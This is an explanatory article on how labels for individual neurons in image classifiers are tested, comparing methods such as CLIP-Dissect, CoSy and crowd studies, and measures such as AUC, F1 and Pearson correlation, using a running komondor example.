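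The choice of comparison set can change which caption scores highest. Suppose a classifier makes many errors on pictures of dogs in snow. "Dog" may be the best caption when these pictures are compared with the whole dataset, but "snow" is more likely to score highest when they are compared with other dog pictures, because "dog" fits both sets. Domino, a method for finding groups of images on which a classifier does badly, makes the second kind of comparison by subtracting the average embedding of the class. VisDiff compares two sets of images directly. A language model proposes differences based on captions of the images, and CLIP ranks the proposals by how well they separate the sets. A caption chosen by comparison describes how a cluster differs from the reference set, so it may leave out what nearly all the pictures show.

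### When the grouping produces the similarity

Clustering algorithms put nearby embeddings together, so the embeddings in a cluster will usually have higher cosines with one another than with the rest. This happens even if the data contain no natural clusters. For example, points spaced evenly around a circle have an average pairwise cosine of 0. If the circle is cut into eight equal arcs, the average cosine within each arc is 0.95, wherever the cuts are made. A few cuts have less effect in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but the cosine within a cluster still isn't evidence that the algorithm found natural clusters.

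In FALCON's search for groups of neurons, Kalibhat and colleagues keep a group only if its images have a high mean cosine similarity in CLIP. They then report that these groups have more similar images than the others, but the threshold guarantees that result. The selection also partly explains the high scores for shared words, because CLIP is used to match the images with captions, and images that are close together in CLIP tend to match the same captions.

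One remedy is to form neuron groups on half of the probe images and score them on the other half. The held-out images used for scoring must be the ones that activate the neurons most strongly, because assigning images to the nearest cluster in the embedding would select for similarity a second time.

Another remedy is to measure similarity with a different encoder, for example by forming clusters with CLIP and then using DINOv2 to check whether the images in each cluster are more similar than those in random groups of the same size. Agreement between encoders is still weaker evidence than a change in the network's behaviour, because both encoders may group images by the same irrelevant background.

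A different version of CLIP provides even less independence. Kulkarni and colleagues trained their added features to match the concept scores of one CLIP model, then computed the best-label scores with a larger one. The added features averaged 0.323 on these scores, compared with 0.238 for the kept features. But they scored lower on steerability, which depends on what LLaVA writes, at 0.231 compared with 0.263.

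## Tests of whether the scores describe the neurons

A label can fit all of a neuron's top-activating images and still misdescribe the neuron. Kalibhat and colleagues found a neuron that responds to komondors. Suppose it responds to nothing else, and a probe set contains 5,900 images of dogs, 50 of which show komondors. The neuron's top 50 images would then all show komondors. The label "dog" fits all 50, but the neuron doesn't respond to the other 5,850 dogs.

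Top images also can't show what a neuron does at lower activations. Oikarinen and Weng looked at random samples from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations for neurons that seemed easy to interpret. The labels suited the top 0.1% quite well, but many images from the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to them. Labels for colours held up better than labels for objects. The poorer fit at 1% and 5% is partly because those ranges can hold more images than the probe set has of the labelled thing. The top 1% of the invented probe set is 500 images, so even a perfect komondor neuron would have 450 pictures of other things among them. Such images count against a label only if they activate the neuron well above its resting level.

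### Neurons whose class is known

In the last layer of a classifier, researchers can check each neuron's label against the name of its class. Oikarinen and Weng did this with a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of scene images. They compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection, an older method that matches the regions where a neuron is active with regions annotated by hand. Both methods chose from the same list of annotated concepts, which included the class names of 267 neurons. CLIP-Dissect picked the exact class name for 58.05% of these neurons and Network Dissection for 43.82%, although only Network Dissection used the annotated regions.

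The result of such a test depends on the word list. When the list was the class names themselves instead of 20,000 common words, CLIP-Dissect's average mpnet cosine on ResNet-50's output neurons rose from 0.53 to 0.97.

A bigger concern is that success in the last layer may not carry over to hidden layers. Training pushes each output neuron, but not hidden neurons, to respond only to one class. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones, and advise against relying too strongly on comparisons based on output neurons.

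Oikarinen and Weng also tested labels in the last hidden layer. For each image, they found the hidden neuron that contributed most to the network's predicted class. They then guessed the image's class from that neuron's label alone, choosing the class name closest in meaning. CLIP-Dissect's labels gave the right class for 10.28% of images, compared with 3.36% for Network Dissection's and 2.31% for MILAN's. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. A wrong guess doesn't prove the label was wrong, since a neuron that detects snow could contribute most to the class "snowmobile". The comparison between methods is more informative, because they all labelled neurons in the same network.

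### Images generated from the label

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests the labels of hidden neurons by using an image generator to make a set of pictures, usually 50, from each label. The network under study then processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs. If the label is right, the generated pictures should activate the neuron more strongly than the photographs do.

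Write $a_1,\dots,a_n$ for the neuron's activations on the control photographs and $b_1,\dots,b_m$ for its activations on the generated pictures. CoSy computes two scores:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } a_i<b_j}{nm},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}=\frac{\bar b-\bar a}{s_a}.$$

AUC (area under the curve) is the share of all pairs of a generated picture and a control photograph in which the generated picture activates the neuron more. It is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for a random label. MAD (mean activation difference) is the average activation on the generated pictures minus the average on the control photographs, divided by $s_a$, the standard deviation of the activations on the control photographs. AUC can't rise once the two sets are fully separated, but MAD keeps rising as the generated pictures activate the neuron more strongly.

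Kopf and colleagues checked both scores on output neurons of four networks. The true class names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 and MADs of 6.5 to 13.1, while random class names had AUCs of 0.44 to 0.49 and MADs close to 0. So CoSy's scores can separate a right label from an arbitrary one, but this is much easier than separating "komondor" from "dog".

They then labelled 50 random neurons in a late layer of each of six networks. One of the methods they compared, INVERT, searches an annotated dataset's class labels for the one that best separates a neuron's high activations from its low ones. The averages below are calculated from their results for the separate networks.

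| Method | Average AUC | Lowest and highest AUC | Average MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 0.78 to 0.95 | 3.5 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.96 | 3.0 |
| MILAN | 0.56 | 0.44 to 0.65 | 0.4 |

INVERT had the higher AUC in four networks, and CLIP-Dissect had the higher MAD in five. Kopf and colleagues note that INVERT may have an advantage on AUC because it uses AUC to choose its labels. MILAN did little better than chance. Some of its labels, such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", are hard to turn into a picture, so a low score may result from a poor generated image as well as from a poor label.

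In a ResNet-18, all methods scored lower in earlier layers. Kopf and colleagues included an adapted form of FALCON in this comparison, and it had AUCs of about 0.5.

CoSy would catch the mistake in the komondor example, because most pictures generated from "dog" would show other breeds and leave the neuron inactive. It can miss the opposite mistake. If a neuron responds to all dogs and its label is "komondor", the generated komondors activate it strongly and the label gets a high score.

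### Missing and extra concept labels

Oikarinen and colleagues put these errors into a common framework in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They represent a neuron as a list of its activations on the probe images, and a concept as a list of which images show it. Nearly every published test of a neuron label is then a way of comparing the two lists.

Recall is the share of the neuron's strongly activating images that show the concept, and precision is the share of the concept's images that strongly activate the neuron. For the komondor neuron, "dog" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 50/5,900, or 0.8%. Asking people whether a label fits the top images measures only recall. The mean image-text cosine in effect also measures only recall. If we replaced each cosine with 1 when the image shows the concept and 0 when it doesn't, the mean over the top images would equal the recall.

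Oikarinen and colleagues propose two checks for any such measure. Both start from the correct concept list for a neuron. The missing-labels check deletes a random half of the images marked as showing the concept, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels check marks as many additional images at random, which imitates a label that is too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both checks. A measure passed if, in each check, its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons.

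The first two columns of figures below are calculated for an ideal neuron, which has an activation of 1 on every image of its concept and 0 on all others. One image in 1,000 shows the concept. The correct list scores 1 on every measure. The last two columns give the share of real neurons and similar units, in vision and language models, for which the score fell.

| Measure | Ideal neuron, half missing | Ideal neuron, doubled | Score fell, half missing | Score fell, doubled |
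|---|---|---|---|---|
| recall | 0.50 | 1 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| precision | 1 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC, as in CoSy | over 0.999 | 0.75 | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| MAD, not divided by $s_a$ | over 0.999 | 0.50 | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| activation-concept cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Pearson correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

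Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures, and only the last five in the table passed. IoU (intersection over union) divides the number of images that both show the concept and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one. F1 combines precision and recall, and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over different cut-offs for the concept score.

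Most failures come from rare concepts. If one image in 1,000 shows the concept and half of these lose their mark, the wrongly unmarked images make up only 0.05% of the total and hardly affect the average activation of the unmarked ones, so MAD barely changes. When a concept occurs in more than 10% of images, most measures detect the missing marks.

AUC and MAD suit tests with generated pictures because these tests count every control photograph as lacking the concept, although some show it. Both measures tolerate such missing labels, but for the same reason they don't reveal when a neuron's label is too narrow.

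WPMI, the basis of CLIP-Dissect's scores, passed or failed depending on its settings. Correlation failed the extra-labels check when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it on a sample of half top images and half random ones, a common way to save money. Such a sample contains far too many top images, which makes correlation behave more like recall.

A second experiment used neurons whose concepts were known to test how consistently each measure scored correct labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random scores would give about 0, Pearson correlation reached 0.88, the activation-concept cosine 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU and F1 0.81, and recall 0.67. Correlation is the safer of the top two, since a neuron's resting level can distort the cosine. But passing the checks is only a minimum requirement, and this second comparison relies mostly on output neurons, so the doubt about hidden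 neurons applies here too.

### Human judgements

People have mostly judged a label by the images that most activate its neuron. Oikarinen and Weng showed two evaluators the ten top images for each of 500 random neurons from two networks and asked whether CLIP-Dissect's label matched. A "yes" counted as 1, a "maybe" as 0.5 and a "no" as 0, and the average was 0.655. Labels that all got "maybe" would average 0.5 without a single clear match, so the average is not the share of neurons with a good match, though Oikarinen and Weng describe it that way. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of neurons and opposite answers for only 2.4%.

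They later repeated the study with crowd workers, who rated their agreement with each label from 1 to 5. The average was 3.57. Labels drawn at random from the word list averaged 2.61, which is a more useful baseline than the bottom of the scale.

To test FALCON, Kalibhat and colleagues showed crowd workers a neuron's images and its concepts and asked which concepts were relevant. They report a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.84 for the top five concepts. Precision is the share of FALCON's concepts that the workers accepted, so it does not measure how the neuron responds to other images of those concepts. For example, "dog" would count as relevant to the komondor images even if the neuron did not respond to other breeds.

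Studies of how similar a neuron's images look to each other do not test its label. Even if the clarity scores of Dreyer and colleagues agreed perfectly with human judgement, that would not show whether any label fits.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether a neuron's label fit images from the whole range of its activations, and used the answers to estimate the Pearson correlation between label and activation. Having three people check every image in the ImageNet validation set would cost about $600 per label. They reduced this to $0.72 by choosing 90 images per label and paying two people to check each. They mainly chose images likely to affect the correlation, based on the neuron's activations and SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept was present, and then weighted the answers to correct for this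 selection.

Human error was a serious problem, because the crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time. In the invented probe set, 50 images show komondors and 49,950 don't. At that error rate, one worker checking them all would mark about 44 of the komondors and 6,500 other images as komondors. The correlation for the perfect label "komondor" would then be 0.07 instead of 1.

To correct for this, they used Bayes' rule to combine the two answers with a prior, an initial estimate of how likely the image is to show the concept. One prior was 1% for every image, and another was SigLIP's estimate. With the 1% prior, two "yes" answers raise the probability only to 31%.

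The table gives the average correlations for 100 random neurons in each of two networks. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but here it was limited to one concept. MAIA is a language-model agent that runs its own experiments on a neuron.

| Method | ResNet-50, 1% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Vision transformer, 1% prior | Vision transformer, SigLIP prior |
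|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |

Linear Explanations ranked first throughout. It is also the only one of the five methods designed to explain the whole range of activations, which is what this study measures. The best methods based on language models didn't beat CLIP-Dissect overall, perhaps because they use only the images that activate a neuron most and produce labels that are too specific.

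All the correlations are low. Even at 0.238, a label accounts for less than 6% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Some of the shortfall comes from human error, and some from limiting a label to a single concept. When Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP instead of people to judge the images, letting Linear Explanations use several concepts raised its correlation in the transformer from 0.297 to 0.349.

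### One encoder for choosing and grading

If the same encoder is used to choose a neuron's label and to grade it, the grade repeats the encoder's mistakes. Suppose the encoder's score for word $m$ is $q_m+e_m$, where $q_m$ is how well the word fits the neuron and $e_m$ is the encoder's error. Taking the highest of 20,000 scores favours words with large positive errors. If the same encoder then grades the chosen word, the grade contains the same error.

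In the earlier example of 20,000 unsuitable words, the average score was 0.15 and the best word scored about 0.23. If that difference is all error, a second encoder with independent errors would score the best word at about 0.15, showing that it has no real advantage. If the two encoders' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second would score it at about 0.19. Encoders trained on similar web captions probably share many errors, so using a second encoder removes only part of the problem.

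Using new images doesn't remove it either. If printed words lead CLIP to label a shop-sign neuron "pizza", another set of top images with the same kind of signs will confirm the label.

The crowd study by Oikarinen and colleagues offers rare evidence of how much this matters, because Linear Explanations chose its labels with SigLIP, which the study also used for one of its grading priors. In ResNet-50, Linear Explanations led CLIP-Dissect by 0.028 with the 1% prior and 0.029 with the SigLIP prior, so using SigLIP in grading made almost no difference. In the vision transformer, the lead grew from 0.028, little more than one standard error, to 0.052 with the SigLIP prior. Part of that increase must come from better correction of human errors, because INVERT, which doesn't use SigLIP, also scored higher with the SigLIP prior in both networks.

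However, the SigLIP prior, which ranges from 0.001 to 0.999, can outweigh the workers' answers. If SigLIP's estimate that an image shows a concept is 99.9% and both workers say it doesn't, the combined probability is still 96%. Results with the 1% prior are therefore better evidence about labels chosen with SigLIP, even if they are noisier.

The effect can also be less visible. Kopf and colleagues chose CoSy's image generator and prompts by comparing generated and real pictures in CLIP's embedding space, so CLIP had some influence on the pictures later used to grade CLIP-Dissect's labels. This influence is weaker than when CLIP grades labels directly, because the final score is computed from the neuron's activations.

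A simple check would be to label the same neurons with two encoders and count how often the labels agree. Disagreement would show that a label depends on the encoder, but the two encoders could also agree because they make the same errors.

### Interventions on images and neurons

Removing the labelled object from a picture tests whether that object causes the neuron's activation. *LINE* (2026), which introduces a labelling method based on a language model, reports such a test on a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. When a generative model removed only the volcano from one picture and only the steam train from another, the activations of the neurons with those labels fell to almost zero.

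Removing the object from the picture separates its effect on the neuron from that of its usual surroundings, which a high cosine can't do. But two examples don't show how often labels pass this test, and a proper control would remove another object of similar size from the same picture. A label that is too broad would also pass. For a neuron that responds only to komondors, the label "dog" would pass because removing the komondor also removes a dog. Replacing the komondor with a poodle would distinguish "komondor" from "dog".

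Ji and colleagues point out that switching off a neuron shows how much a network relies on it, but doesn't test whether the neuron's description is right. For example, when Bai and colleagues switched off the neurons labelled pink and purple in a satellite-image classifier, the classifier lost accuracy. It would have lost just as much if those neurons had had other labels.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* distinguishes input-based labels, which describe the images that activate a neuron, from output-based labels, which describe how the neuron's activation affects the network's output. A neuron may need a different label of each kind. For example, a neuron that responds to snow might mainly raise the probability of "snowmobile". Cosine similarity between a label's embedding and those of the neuron's top-activating images can support only the input-based label. To test an output-based label,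 researchers have to change the neuron's activation and check whether the output changes in the way the label describes.

### Choosing a measure

The tests agree most about which methods are best and worst. CLIP-Dissect did well on output neurons, in CoSy, and in the crowd study of the whole activation range. CoSy and the crowd study use different kinds of evidence, and neither measures what CLIP-Dissect maximises. MILAN did badly on the class-prediction test, in CoSy, and in SigLIP's automated scoring. The order of the other methods depends on the test. INVERT nearly matched CLIP-Dissect in CoSy but fell behind it in the crowd study, and Describe-and-Dissect came second in ResNet-50 and last in the vision transformer when the prior was 1%.

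FALCON's results conflict most sharply, because human raters scored it highly but its CoSy scores were close to chance. The two tests examined different things. FALCON normally labels only neurons with enough strongly activating images, while CoSy drew neurons at random. The human raters also judged FALCON's concepts against the images that had produced them.

The tests also differ on early layers. Human ratings of CLIP-Dissect's labels were highest in the first layer, where many neurons respond to colours, and did not rise steadily after that. CoSy's scores rose from layer to layer. But CoSy didn't test that first layer, and image generators have trouble with abstract prompts such as "white objects", so its low scores for early layers don't prove that early neurons are harder to describe.

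Which measure to use depends on what a label is supposed to tell us.

| Question | Suitable measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the label fit the strongest images? | human ratings of top images, or the mean image-text cosine | labels that are too broad |
| Do new pictures of the concept activate the neuron? | CoSy's AUC and MAD, or precision | labels that are too narrow |
| Does the label predict activations across the probe set? | Pearson correlation | concepts absent from the probe set |
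| Does the label predict which images activate the neuron strongly? | AUPRC, IoU or F1 | differences in strength among those images |
| Does the labelled object cause the activation? | removing or replacing it in the picture | other things that also activate the neuron |
| What does the neuron do to the output? | changing its activation | which images activate it |

Correlation is the best general choice when concept labels are available for the whole probe set. When they aren't, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that future studies use a less demanding method, estimating recall from people's judgments of the top images and precision from generated images, then combining the two as F1. For the komondor neuron, "dog" has perfect recall but an F1 of 0.02, while "komondor" has an F1 of 1.
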